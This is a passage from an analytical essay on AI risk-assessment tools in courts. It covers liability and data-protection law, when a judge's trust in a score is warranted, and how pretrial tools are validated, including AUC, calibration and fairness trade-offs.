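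Only three kinds of damage qualify: death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property; and the loss or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use for work. Loss of liberty is not one of them, and financial loss, discrimination and invasion of privacy don't qualify on their own.

A man who spends two months in jail because of defective software therefore has no claim under the directive for the detention itself. If the detention gives him a depressive illness that a doctor certifies, he can claim for the illness and the income he loses because of it, but not for wages he lost only because he was in jail. He may have a claim on another basis under national law, which the directive leaves intact, but he would usually have to prove fault.

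A family in June Rodgers's position would have a stronger claim, because death is one of the harms covered. The Third Circuit's objection that a formula isn't tangible would not matter if the developer supplied software. The developer also couldn't reduce its liability because someone else's decision contributed to the harm, though the family would still have to prove that the defect was one of the causes.

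They could still lose. Information is not a product under the directive, so it might not cover a foundation that only published a table of points. The directive applies only to commercial activity, although that can include giving a product away. A developer is also not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defence.

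Under the directive, a developer may therefore owe damages to a victim's family if its defective software scores a dangerous man too low, but will usually owe nothing to a harmless man whom the software scores too high. Judges already have more to fear from releasing someone than from detaining him, and this rule gives developers a financial reason to err on the side of detention too.

### When a score is already the decision

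Data-protection law offers a different route because it gives people rights over how others process information about them, whatever kind of harm they suffer. In the EU, people have a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. This rule doesn't seem to cover advice to a judge, since the judge makes the decision.

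The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, makes it harder to escape responsibility that way. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative score from SCHUFA, the German credit agency. She asked the agency to explain the score. It told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

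The CJEU rejected this division of labour. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU held that if a lender draws strongly on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise the woman could not get an explanation, because the agency could refuse on the ground that it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't explain a formula it had never seen. The lawyer Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the legal duty now falls on the agency as well as the lender.

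A judge with a COMPAS score is in much the same position as the bank, and by the court's reasoning her power to disagree isn't enough. *AI Across the Criminal Justice System* (MacKenzie, 2026), an article by a retired judge and a prosecutor, warns that a risk tool can become an automatic trigger for detention. If judges in a county detain nearly everyone who scores a 5, the score is advisory in name only, and the people who produce it should have to justify it as they would a decision.

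A high rate of agreement with a score doesn't by itself prove that judges rely on it strongly. They might have read the file and reached the same view. To tell the difference, we would need to know whether the judges would have decided differently if the score had been lower and everything else the same. The CJEU didn't examine this because it accepted the German court's account of the facts, and it didn't set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

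An automated decision of this kind is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. A public body usually relies on a law, which must include safeguards. The person must at least be able to have a human intervene, give her view and challenge the result.

The SCHUFA ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which applies to civil courts but not to prosecuting crimes or carrying out sentences. A separate 2016 directive covers those and contains a similar ban on fully automated decisions. A criminal court might therefore follow the same reasoning, but the ruling doesn't oblige it to.

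Enforcement is also weaker. The woman in the SCHUFA case complained to a data-protection regulator and then challenged its refusal to act. Under both laws, regulators have no power to supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, so a defendant would have to raise the point in her own case or on appeal. Neither law would help a defendant in the United States.

### One wrong entry

Suppose police arrest a 30-year-old woman called Cole for theft. She has another charge pending and one old misdemeanour conviction. On the PSA's public scale for the risk of a new arrest, she has four points, which convert to a score of 3 out of 6. But a clerk in the state police records office has added another woman's burglary conviction and prison sentence to her file. The felony adds one point and the prison sentence adds two. Her seven points convert to a score of 5, at which the county's policy recommends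 detention.

Judge Avery would have released Cole if her score had been a 3. Instead, Avery follows the recommendation and detains Cole. Six weeks later a new lawyer spots the mistake and the court frees Cole, who has lost her job.

| Who | What they must explain | Are they to blame? | Would they pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the points work | No, the formula handled the false fact as designed | No |
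| Police records office | How the entry got there | Yes, if the clerk skipped a routine identity check | In the EU, quite possibly; in the US, it depends on state law |
| Pretrial staff | Which records they used | Only if they ignored a sign of error | Rarely |
| Court administration | Why nobody checked the record with Cole | Yes, if it knew such errors were common | Rarely |
| County officials | Why a 5 means detention | Not for the entry | No |
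| Cole's first lawyer | Why he didn't catch it | Yes, if he never went through the record with her | Possibly, to Cole |
| Judge Avery | The detention | It depends on what she heard and read | No, she is immune |

The records office is the best target for a lawsuit. EU law requires personal data to be accurate, including in criminal justice, and lets people claim compensation for harm caused by unlawful processing. Unlike the right to compensation under the product liability directive, this right isn't limited to a fixed list of types of damage. In the United States, Cole's claim would depend on how far her state allows people to sue it for negligence, and many states allow such suits only in limited circumstances.

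Whether Avery is to blame depends on the hearing. If the record looked ordinary and nobody objected, she had no reason to doubt the record. If Cole said she had never been to prison and Avery moved on without asking anyone to check, Avery is to blame for the detention as well as answerable for it, though she still won't have to pay. The same is true if the file contained pay slips from the months when Cole was supposedly in prison.

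The officials who set the threshold decided how much the error would matter, though they didn't cause it. Under a policy that required weekly reporting for a score of 5, the same false entry would have taken up a few hours of Cole's time. They should have expected some records to be wrong, so they need a good reason for letting a two-point difference decide whether someone is released or jailed.

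Cole herself could have found the mistake in seconds, because she knows whether she has been to prison. The court administration could show every defendant the nine facts before the hearing at very little cost. If it learns about Cole's case and still doesn't, it is to blame for the next such mistake.

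## What makes trust in an AI adviser justified rather than convenient?

Judge Brook has followed his county's pretrial risk score for two years. It saves him hours every week, and as far as he can tell it has been right. He says he trusts it. He needs to settle whether he has good reason to trust it now, before a failure raises the question of who is to blame.

### Can a judge trust a machine, or only rely on it?

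Reliance means acting on advice, whatever one believes about the adviser. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing trusted. New Jersey's judges must consider the PSA, so a judge there may rely on a score she doesn't trust. Many people also trust advisers who aren't trustworthy.

The philosopher Annette Baier, who began the modern debate in 1986, thought that people can rely on objects but not trust them. She distinguished trust from reliance by how people react to failure. Someone whose alarm clock breaks is disappointed, but someone whose friend promised to wake her and forgot may feel betrayed. Baier thought this was because we expect goodwill from friends but not from clocks. Onora O'Neill objected that a patient can trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting any goodwill. Katherine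 Hawley proposed that trusting people means believing they have made a commitment and relying on them to keep it.

A scoring formula has no goodwill, profession or commitments. On all these accounts of trust, Brook can rely on the score, but he could trust only those behind it, such as a company that has promised to retest its tool every year.

Nguyen disagrees in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*. He argues that one form of trust is to stop asking whether something will do its job, and that people trust objects in this way all the time. An experienced climber doesn't think about whether the rope will hold, which leaves her free to think about the climb. After a head-on collision with a driver who had lost control, Nguyen relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of them, but he couldn't stop worrying about them, which he describes as a loss of trust.

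One reply is that trust in a device is really trust in its makers. Nguyen answers that a climber deciding whether to use an old rope cares about what has happened to that rope, and the manufacturer's intentions don't help her decide.

The dispute is partly about what "trust" means, and Nguyen accepts that his account describes only one form of it. But that form matters for judges because they can have it without noticing. He imagines a researcher who studies how memory fails and still acts on her own memories without a second thought. Similarly, a judge could lecture on the dangers of AI and still accept every score it gives him.

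Under official guidance, judges are supposed to verify what AI systems produce. In Nguyen's terms, they should rely on the output without trusting it, like a runner who has to cross muddy ground and tests each step. Nobody can treat everything that way for long, because attention is limited, so people stop questioning some things. Nguyen says this makes trust both efficient and dangerous, since it saves effort by removing checks. A judge with a full docket will also stop questioning something, so the issue is what would entitle her to do so.

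### Trust that matches the system, and trust that the system causes

In 2004, the engineering researchers John Lee and Katrina See made the influential argument that a person's trust in automation should match what it can do. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's court rules on AI, uses their idea to explain what those rules demand. Trust has to match the system's ability at each task. A research tool might find relevant cases well but summarise long records badly, so a judge who trusts it equally for both trusts it too much for summaries or too little for searches.

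Trust can also match a tool's quality by accident, which is why *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) distinguishes appropriate trust from warranted trust. A judge who trusts an excellent tool because its reports look professional has the right amount of trust, but she would trust a bad tool just as much if its reports looked the same.

Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, rule out this kind of luck by counting trust as warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They also require the person to say what she trusts the system to do, which they call a contract. "The PSA is good" is too vague to be a contract, but "Defendants with this score will miss court about as often as the county's published figures indicate" would qualify because it could be shown to be false. They cite research in which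 an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without making the doctors significantly more accurate.

Warranted trust can come from understanding how a system reaches its results and agreeing with that method. It can also come from evidence about how the system behaves, such as test results, its record in real use or the opinion of experts who have examined it. The PSA's nine factors are public, so a judge can assess some of its method herself. The weights in COMPAS are secret, so she has to rely almost entirely on evidence about its behavior. That evidence is weak unless the test cases resemble the cases in which she will use the tool.

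In *Beyond transparency* (2025), the philosopher Juan Durán defends computational reliabilism. On this view, a person is justified in believing a program's output, even without seeing how the program works, if it tends to produce true outputs across the range of cases it might meet. Scientists trust microscopes because makers build them according to the laws of optics, users know what they are looking at, and other scientists can dispute the findings. Durán looks for the same mixture of technical tests, sound scientific practice and outside scrutiny as evidence that software is reliable.

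His main example shows why a good test result is not enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort about 1,850 ID photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original labels corresponded to something in the photos.

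Durán accepts that the network sorted these photos well, but denies that this justifies believing that a man is a criminal because of his face. Developers can produce high accuracy by choosing the data and settings, and nothing outside the test supports the idea that faces reveal crime. Risk scores are much better supported, since past offences do predict later ones, but they raise a milder version of the same problem. Arrests depend on where police make them as well as on who commits crimes, so a judge shouldn't assume that a tool that predicts arrests accurately predicts crime just as accurately.

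Computational reliabilism began as a theory of computer simulations. *Grounds for trust* (2019) lists four sources of their reliability: checks that the program computes and represents what it should, checks that its results survive changes in its assumptions, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. It calls expert knowledge a rather weak source on its own. It also holds that anyone who appeals to a checking procedure should be able to give reasons for thinking it reliable. If a company tells a court that experts have validated its tool, the court still has to ask how they did it.

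The theory's weakness is that it sets no threshold. *Grounds for trust* offers no way to measure how much each source contributes, so two careful people could agree on all the evidence about a tool and still disagree about whether it is enough to justify trusting the tool in a detention hearing.

### Would Brook's trust fall if the system got worse?

Jacovi and Miller's definition leads to a test in which researchers measure how much someone trusts a system, make the system better or worse, and then measure the trust again. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

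Suppose that after a faulty software update in Brook's county, the share of released defendants with low scores who are rearrested before trial rises from 5% to 15%. The report looks the same and arrives as quickly as before.

Brook trusts the tool because it saves him hours and because, in his experience, its scores have been right. He still saves the same number of hours, so any trust based on them won't change. His experience with the scores is a more promising reason because it at least concerns the scores themselves, but it may not show him that the tool has become less accurate. If he releases 20 low-scoring defendants over the next few months, he should expect one arrest at the old rate and three at the new one. Even at the new rate, there is about a 40% chance that he will see two or fewer, which would have been unremarkable while the tool was working. This assumes that he hears about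 every arrest. He will also never learn which of the people he detained were harmless.

Brook would notice an obvious failure, such as first-time shoplifters with clean records all getting the highest score. But if the tool started making the error that matters most to him three times as often, he probably wouldn't notice, at least for a long time. His trust is therefore mostly unwarranted even if the tool is excellent today, and he will never find this out if it stays excellent.

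Judge Avery, in a neighbouring county, doesn't examine the formula either, but every three months her court administration compares the scores of all released defendants with their later arrests, and it withdraws the tool if the scores become less accurate. Among 1,000 low-scoring defendants, the same failure would mean about 150 arrests instead of 50, a difference that chance could not plausibly explain. Avery's trust would fall within months, although she may never have looked at a statistic herself.

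The comparison shows how a busy judge could reasonably stop questioning individual scores, provided that someone else is checking the tool and she can learn what they find. Her trust would still lag behind changes in the tool's accuracy, and the defendants who came before her in those three months would be harmed by the delay. A court could also test its judges directly by making some scores less accurate and seeing whether the judges rely on them less, but it should do this only with closed cases.

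Trust is sometimes justified by the good it does, so Brook might reply that saving time is a good reason to trust the formula. Parents may lend a teenager the car without being sure he will drive carefully, because they hope their trust will make him more responsible. This can work because a teenager responds to being trusted, whereas a formula produces the same score whether Brook trusts it or not.

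If defendants are sitting in jail because the judge has no time to hear them, a faster tool that works is better for them than a slower one. That gives Brook a reason to want a reliable tool, but speed is not evidence that his tool is reliable. Checking a language model's output may also take up much of the time the tool saved, a problem that legal scholars cited by Williams call the "verification-value paradox".

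Another difficulty with letting Brook decide that the risk is worth taking is that the defendant bears most of it. Jacovi and Miller treat accepting a risk as part of trust, and their example is a loan officer who stands to lose if a credit score is wrong. When a defendant's score is too high, Brook loses little, but the defendant loses his liberty, and nobody asked him whether he trusts the tool.

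### Recommendations with no correct answer

Avery's county can compare scores with arrests, but if a judge asks a language model which of two sentences would be better, no later event will show whether the model's answer was right.

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a substitute. They change the question in various ways and see how far the recommendation survives. A judge might ask whether drug treatment or a short jail term is better for a man who stole to pay for drugs, and the model might recommend treatment. Their procedure would then go as follows:

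1. Ask the identical question ten more times, then reword it or list jail first. If the answer ever flips, the recommendation has no warrant.
2. Ask about narrower cases, such as men who have already dropped out of treatment. If the answer flips only here, the warrant is conditional, and the judge needs to find out whether this man has dropped out.
3. Ask about broader or neighbouring cases, such as theft in general. If the answer flips only at this stage, the warrant is basic, and the judge shouldn't carry the advice over to other cases.
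4. If the answer never flips, the warrant is strong.

The researchers tried this with seven models on 100 everyday and professional choices. The number of recommendations with no warrant ranged from 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 81 for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. A model's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether its recommendation had a warrant. Two models reported 100% confidence when asked whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, then changed their answers when asked again.

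Vardi and Sedoc couldn't compare the categories with correct answers, so they had about 21 people answer each question. Recommendations tended to have stronger warrant when people agreed on the answer. This relationship was statistically significant for six of the seven models, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.59. In a separate set of 40 questions that experts had graded or reviewed in advance, the best model's results matched the intended category 60% of the time.

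Agreement among people is some evidence that a question has a clear answer, but it doesn't show that the model gave the right one. A model that recommended jail for everybody would never change its answer, so it would always be placed in the highest category. Vardi and Sedoc also point out that the procedure may overstate how well supported an answer is, because nobody can try every variation. They did not test sentencing decisions. A judge therefore learns much more from a failure than from a pass. She can carry out the first step in a few minutes, and if the answer depends on which option she typed first, it deserves no weight.

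### If the system is better than the judge, should she defer?

If a risk tool has passed every reasonable test and predicts better than Avery does, there is a serious argument that she should accept its advice without weighing it.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, writing about human authority, held that an authority is legitimate for someone if she would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following its directives than by working things out for herself. The directive then replaces those reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) extended this from action to belief. If a person conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes, that belief should replace her own reasons on the matter.

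Suppose the tool is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no predictions, Avery is right in 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 38 cases, and the tool will be right in 24 of these and Avery in 14. If she always goes with her own view, she will get 70 predictions right instead of the 80 she would get by following the tool. Overriding the tool helps only if she can pick out the disagreements in which she is more likely to be right than it is.

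Replacing her own view with the score also stops Avery from counting the same fact twice. A missed court date already adds points to a PSA score. If she sees a high score and then treats the missed date as a further sign of risk, she gives it more weight than the evidence supports.

One objection is that a judge has to consider what an offender deserves, which a risk tool doesn't measure. Two men may be equally likely to reoffend but deserve different sentences, because one planned a fraud for months and the other stole food. A system trained on past sentences could recommend a whole sentence, but it would do so by predicting what judges have usually done. It could predict that very accurately and still reproduce every habit they ought to give up. Raz's own condition limits the argument here, since an authority can replace only the reasons it handles better than the person who defers to it.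 The objection is weaker for pretrial release, where the judge mostly has to decide how likely the defendant is to miss court or commit a crime.

The judge may also have information that the system lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in 1954. A formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, as he does most weeks, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. A place on a treatment programme might be a similar reason to set the score aside, but if Avery had replaced all her own reasons with the score, she would have no way to recognise it.

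Defenders of deference reply that people see exceptions too readily. A judge who feels that this defendant is different will often be responding to something irrelevant or already included in the score. Experiments are needed to test whether judges' overrides improve on the scores. Until then, a sensible compromise would let Avery depart from the prediction because of a fact the tool doesn't count, if she writes that fact down. The court could then check whether such facts turned out to matter.

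The last objection is that a defendant is owed reasons from a person, even if the tool never makes a mistake. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, report a worry among scholars that AI could remove from legal judgments the human ability to take someone's emotions and circumstances into account. The philosopher John Tasioulas argued in 2023 that debates about AI judges focus too much on whether the decisions are correct. He argued that people also have an interest in how a court reaches a decision, including whether the court can explain it, whether someone answers for it, and whether the person judging stands in a reciprocal relationship with the person judged. He doesn't rule out that machines could properly replace judges in some contexts.

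In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq doubted that people have a general right to have a human decide, partly because human decisions can also be opaque and biased. He suggested that a right to a machine decision that meets proper standards might serve them better.

Huq makes a strong case against comparing a flawed machine with an ideal judge. A defendant gains little from a human decision if it comes from Brook, who has read one page. But Huq's argument is mainly about who should decide, and a judge who consults a tool is still supposed to be deciding. She can accept its estimate of the risk, but she still owes the defendant her own answer to the separate question of why that risk justifies taking away his liberty. If she defers to the tool on the sentence itself, or lets a language model supply the reasons, she has delegated the judgment she owed him.

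The deference argument therefore shows only that a judge should usually accept a prediction from a tool that demonstrably predicts better than she does, unless she knows a relevant fact that the prediction leaves out. The argument gives her no reason to accept the tool's recommendation about what should happen to the defendant.

### What justified trust requires

A judge's trust in an AI adviser is justified when it rests on evidence that the system is reliable for the task at hand and would weaken if that evidence weakened. Meeting this standard depends on the tool, the judge and the court.

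Trust in an AI tool is justified only if the tool is fit for the particular task. Even excellent evidence about the tool isn't enough if it concerns a different task. Official approval and a judge's own experience can both mislead in this way. Williams reports that when New York's court system approves an AI product for its judges and staff, the approval means that the product is technologically safe to use, not that it suits any given task. Similarly, a judge whose language model has summarised short motions well for a year has learned little about how it will handle a 500-page trial record.

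A judge can't tell how much weight an AI tool's advice deserves unless somebody knows the tool's error rates. Williams divides the problem into how often a tool fails, how serious the failures are, and how likely someone is to catch them in time. That likelihood depends on the type of error, since an invented case is much easier to catch than a missing precedent. Under New York's model rule, people who use AI in court filings should understand each tool's "capabilities and limitations". Williams finds that most of the necessary evidence doesn't exist for legal AI, and that courts have relied on training, checklists and instructions to review instead.

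Testing has to be independent, because even an honest developer may choose the data and settings that show its product at its best. Kieslich and colleagues note that EU law leaves risk assessment mainly to the companies themselves, which have an interest in the result. Testers also have to repeat their tests, because developers update language models constantly, sometimes without changing the name. A judge can't do this between hearings. Williams mentions one who improvised reliability experiments while deciding a dispute, and argues that trial judges shouldn't have to.

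A reliable tool can still lead to bad decisions if the judge misuses it. She might mistake a COMPAS decile for a probability, or apply a good prediction to a question it doesn't address. She needs to accept the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which takes time, training and some idea of where the tool tends to fail. An instruction to be careful won't supply these. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a law firm's written policy required its lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of them filed invented material.

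An error rate measured over thousands of cases does not show whether the advice is right for a particular defendant. The defendant often knows things that no tester could, as Cole knew that she had never been to prison. Justified trust therefore requires contestability, the affected person's practical ability to learn of the advice, test it and have an error corrected. If defendants rarely find mistakes, the judge also gains some evidence that the records are sound, but only if the defendants had a real chance to object.

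Finally, someone must answer for the tool's failures. A court could meet every other condition on the day it adopts a tool and meet none of them two years later, because the population changes, the software changes, and the person who ran the tests leaves. Avery's trust is sensitive to the tool's performance only because an office in her county is responsible for checking the tool and has the power to withdraw it. A formula can't make the commitments that Hawley's account of trust requires, but that office can promise to keep testing the formula, and judges and defendants can hold the office to its promise.

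## What must be shown about a system before a judge relies on it?

Companies that sell risk tools often call them "validated", which means that someone has compared the scores with what people later did. The office that checks scores for Judge Avery's county also needs to know which outcome the researchers measured, how closely the scores matched it, and whether the people they studied resemble the county's defendants.

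### Rearrest is not crime

Most studies of risk tools count new arrests or convictions, because police and courts record these. But many crimes go unreported, and some people who are arrested are innocent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that the gap between recorded and actual crime varies with police resources. A tool can therefore do well in these studies partly by predicting where the police will be.

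They place more confidence in studies of missed court dates, which don't depend on policing. But a record of a missed date may not show whether the man fled or his bus was late.

Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, defend pretrial risk assessment tools but want researchers to test them against more than arrests, such as convictions, the charges that prosecutors file and people's own reports of what they did. If a tool predicts all of these about equally well, patterns of policing are a less likely explanation for its success. They also warn against counting crimes that people commit after their case has ended, because a pretrial judge's decision covers only the period before then.

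A sentencing judge has to consider both what an offender deserves and whether a sentence would deter or rehabilitate him, but a risk score doesn't estimate the effect of a sentence. Suppose two men each have a 40% chance of reoffending. Drug treatment might halve that risk for one and do nothing for the other, but their scores would be the same. To find out which sentences reduce reoffending, researchers have to compare similar offenders who received different ones.

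### Ranking people and estimating their risk

The simplest measure of a tool is how often its predictions are right, but this can be misleading. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, if fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a tool can be right more than 95% of the time by predicting that nobody will.

Most studies therefore report the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a tool that always scored reoffenders higher would have an AUC of 1.

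For example, suppose two reoffenders had scores of 5 and 3, and three people who did not reoffend had scores of 4, 2 and 1. Pairing each reoffender with each non-reoffender gives six pairs. The reoffender has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a company doubled all its risk estimates, the AUC would stay the same, but the estimates would be badly wrong. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a tool is well calibrated, about 10 in every 100 people with an estimated risk of 10% will reoffend.

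Judges need calibration because they have to decide whether a risk is high enough to justify a restriction. If Avery learns only that a defendant is riskier than most, she still doesn't know whether the risk is 6% or 60%. To interpret a PSA score, she needs local figures for how often people with each score miss court or are arrested again.

### What the reviews found

*Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed studies of 11 common tools. The AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 in the 16 independent studies with more than 500 people.

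The pretrial review describes its results as typically "good to excellent", while Fazel and colleagues call a similar range "poor to moderate". Researchers have no agreed scale for these labels, so a court should ask for the AUC itself. If a tool predicts reoffending with an AUC of 0.70, and we compare one person who reoffends with one who doesn't, the tool ranks the wrong person as higher risk about three times in ten.

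Calibration is a bigger gap in the evidence. Of the 36 sentencing studies that Fazel and colleagues found, only two reported it, and both concerned Static-99, a tool for men convicted of sexual offences. In the larger study, of 17,455 men, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as the records showed. If it overestimated everyone's risk by the same proportion, a man with a predicted risk of 20% had an actual risk of about 10.5%. In the smaller study the ratio was 1.3, but the margin of error included perfect calibration.

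Small studies and studies by a tool's own developers tended to report higher AUCs. Only seven of the 11 sentencing tools had any independent validation that met the review's criteria. Fazel and colleagues rated 14 of the 16 large independent studies as having a high risk of bias. One common reason was that American researchers could usually see the records of only one state, so a person who moved to another state and reoffended there was counted as not having reoffended. Fazel and colleagues acknowledge that their rating method comes from medicine and may be too strict for studies of crime.

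Better evidence is possible. *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment* describes OxRec, a tool that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending after release. Its developers tested it on separate populations in Sweden and the Netherlands, reported its calibration and published the whole formula. Fazel's review cites OxRec as a better tool, but he helped to develop it, so his warning about developers applies here too.

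### The same tool in another county, ten years later

A tool can work well where its developers tested it and badly somewhere else. The PSA's points come from national data. Suppose Avery's county sends defendants text reminders, and fewer of them miss court as a result. A score of 4 for failure to appear will then correspond to a lower risk there than in a county without reminders. Researchers call this distribution shift, and *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) describes it as an unsolved problem that affects most predictive AI.

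Tools also become outdated. *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) found that the links between risk factors and later arrest differed between people born in different years. A formula built on data from an older generation can therefore make large errors about a younger one.

Advancing Pretrial's research summary, *Pretrial Assessment Tools* (2023), reports that researchers want each place to test a tool before using it, and that professional standards call for further tests later. California law requires regular validation of pretrial tools. According to *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025), it also requires public information about how accurate each tool is and how much weight it gives to each factor.

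A small county may have too few cases to test a system well. Fazel and colleagues cite guidelines that recommend including at least 100 people who had the outcome in question. If 20% of released defendants reoffend, the test needs 500 people. But Desmarais, Monahan and Austin report that typically fewer than 1% to 3% of people are rearrested for a violent crime before trial. At 2%, a test of the PSA's violence flag would need 5,000 released defendants, which could take a small county many years. The county would do better to pool its records with those of similar counties.

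How a county should respond to a bad result depends on what is wrong. If people with a score of 5 reoffend less often than the published figures suggest, the county can recalibrate the tool by replacing those figures with its own. This corrects the percentages, but *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) proves that rescaling the scores in this way can't make them better at separating people who will reoffend from those who won't. If the scores separate the two groups poorly, the county needs different factors or a different tool.

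### What a high-risk flag means

Suppose the county follows 1,000 released defendants, of whom 200 commit a new offence. At the county's cut-off for high risk, the tool flags 60% of those 200 people and 30% of the other 800. It therefore flags 120 people who reoffend and 240 who don't, so only one in three flagged people reoffends.

The county could also choose a lower or higher cut-off:

| Cut-off | Reoffenders flagged | Others flagged | Total flagged | Share of flagged people who reoffend |
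|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 170 of 200 | 480 of 800 | 650 | 26% |
| Middle | 120 of 200 | 240 of 800 | 360 | 33% |
| High | 60 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 140 | 43% |

These figures are invented, but they correspond to an AUC of about 0.69, within the range of real pretrial tools. Moving from the middle cut-off to the high one avoids flagging 160 people who would not have reoffended, but it also misses 60 more reoffenders. AUC measures how well the tool ranks people, which is the same at every cut-off, so it can't be used to choose between them. The best choice depends on how officials weigh the two kinds of mistake. At all three cut-offs, most of the people flagged would not have reoffended.

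A short formula gives the meaning of a flag for any group:

odds of reoffending after a flag = odds before the flag × (share of reoffenders flagged ÷ share of others flagged)

Here the odds of reoffending before the flag are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. The tool flags 60% of reoffenders and 30% of other people, and statisticians call the ratio of these two rates, which is 2, the likelihood ratio. A flag therefore doubles the odds to 1 to 2, which is a one in three chance.

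The same formula shows why violence is hard to predict. If 3% of released defendants will be rearrested for a violent crime, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises a defendant's chance to only about 6%. A flag would need a ratio of about 32 to be right half the time. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* calculates that when between 2% and 5% of people are rearrested for violence, a high-risk flag from a tool that distinguishes between defendants as well as COMPAS does is wrong more often than right.

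Desmarais, Monahan and Austin reject the claim that violence before trial is too rare to predict, because tools predict it much better than chance. Both sides are right. A flag that doubles the risk is informative and could justify an extra phone call from a supervision officer, but it is a weak reason to jail someone, because 94 out of 100 people with that flag would not have been rearrested for violence if released.

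### Why two kinds of fairness conflict

Now suppose the county uses the same tool on a second group of 1,000 people, of whom 400 will reoffend. The tool makes errors at the same rates as before.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 200 | 400 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 120 | 240 |
| Others flagged (30%) | 240 | 180 |
| Total flagged | 360 | 420 |
| **Share of flagged people who reoffend** | **33%** | **57%** |

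The tool is fair in one sense, because a harmless person has a 30% chance of being flagged in either group. But a flagged person in group A is more likely to be harmless than one in group B, so a judge who treats all flagged people alike will be too harsh on those in group A compared with those in group B.

The county could try to make a flag mean the same thing in both groups. Suppose it adjusts the tool so that 57% of flagged people in group A reoffend, as in group B, while still catching 60% of group A's reoffenders. The tool can then flag only 90 of the 800 harmless people in group A, or about 11%. In group B the figure is still 30%, so a harmless person there is almost three times as likely to be flagged.

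Better programming can't remove the conflict. The two groups start with different odds of reoffending. If the tool's error rates are the same for both, a flag multiplies each group's odds by the same number, so the odds still differ afterwards. A useful tool can have equal error rates and flags that imply the same chance of reoffending in both groups only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool never flags someone who wouldn't reoffend.

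This conflict was behind the best-known dispute about COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, in Broward County, Florida, black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to have a high score, while white reoffenders were more likely than black ones to have a low score. *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* notes that, despite these differences, COMPAS may have been well calibrated, meaning that a given score implied a similar risk for black and white defendants.

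Desmarais, Monahan and Austin call ProPublica's analysis flawed and say that studies of other tools don't consistently find the same pattern. The pretrial review found that tools generally predicted about equally well for different racial groups, though three comparisons showed notably lower accuracy for defendants of colour. However, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that such studies mostly check whether scores mean the same thing for each group. Those studies could therefore miss a difference in error rates like the one ProPublica reported.

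*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains how a single cut-off can produce unequal error rates even when the risk estimates are correct. If more people in one group have risks above the cut-off, more of its harmless members will usually be above it too. A county could equalise the error rates by using a different cut-off for each group, but it would then treat people with the same estimated risk differently because of their group.

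The numbers of reoffenders may also be wrong. If police are quicker to arrest people in group B for the same behaviour, part of the difference between 200 and 400 is due to policing. A tool can then seem equally accurate for both groups while overstating the risk in group B.

A judge needs a given score to indicate the same risk for every defendant, but a harmless defendant has more reason to care about his chance of being wrongly flagged as high risk. For each group, courts should publish the actual risk at each score and how often harmless people are wrongly flagged, so that the public can see which kind of unfairness officials have accepted.

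### How often legal AI gets the law wrong

Researchers check AI systems' legal answers against cases and statutes. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of citations from the earliest models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025.

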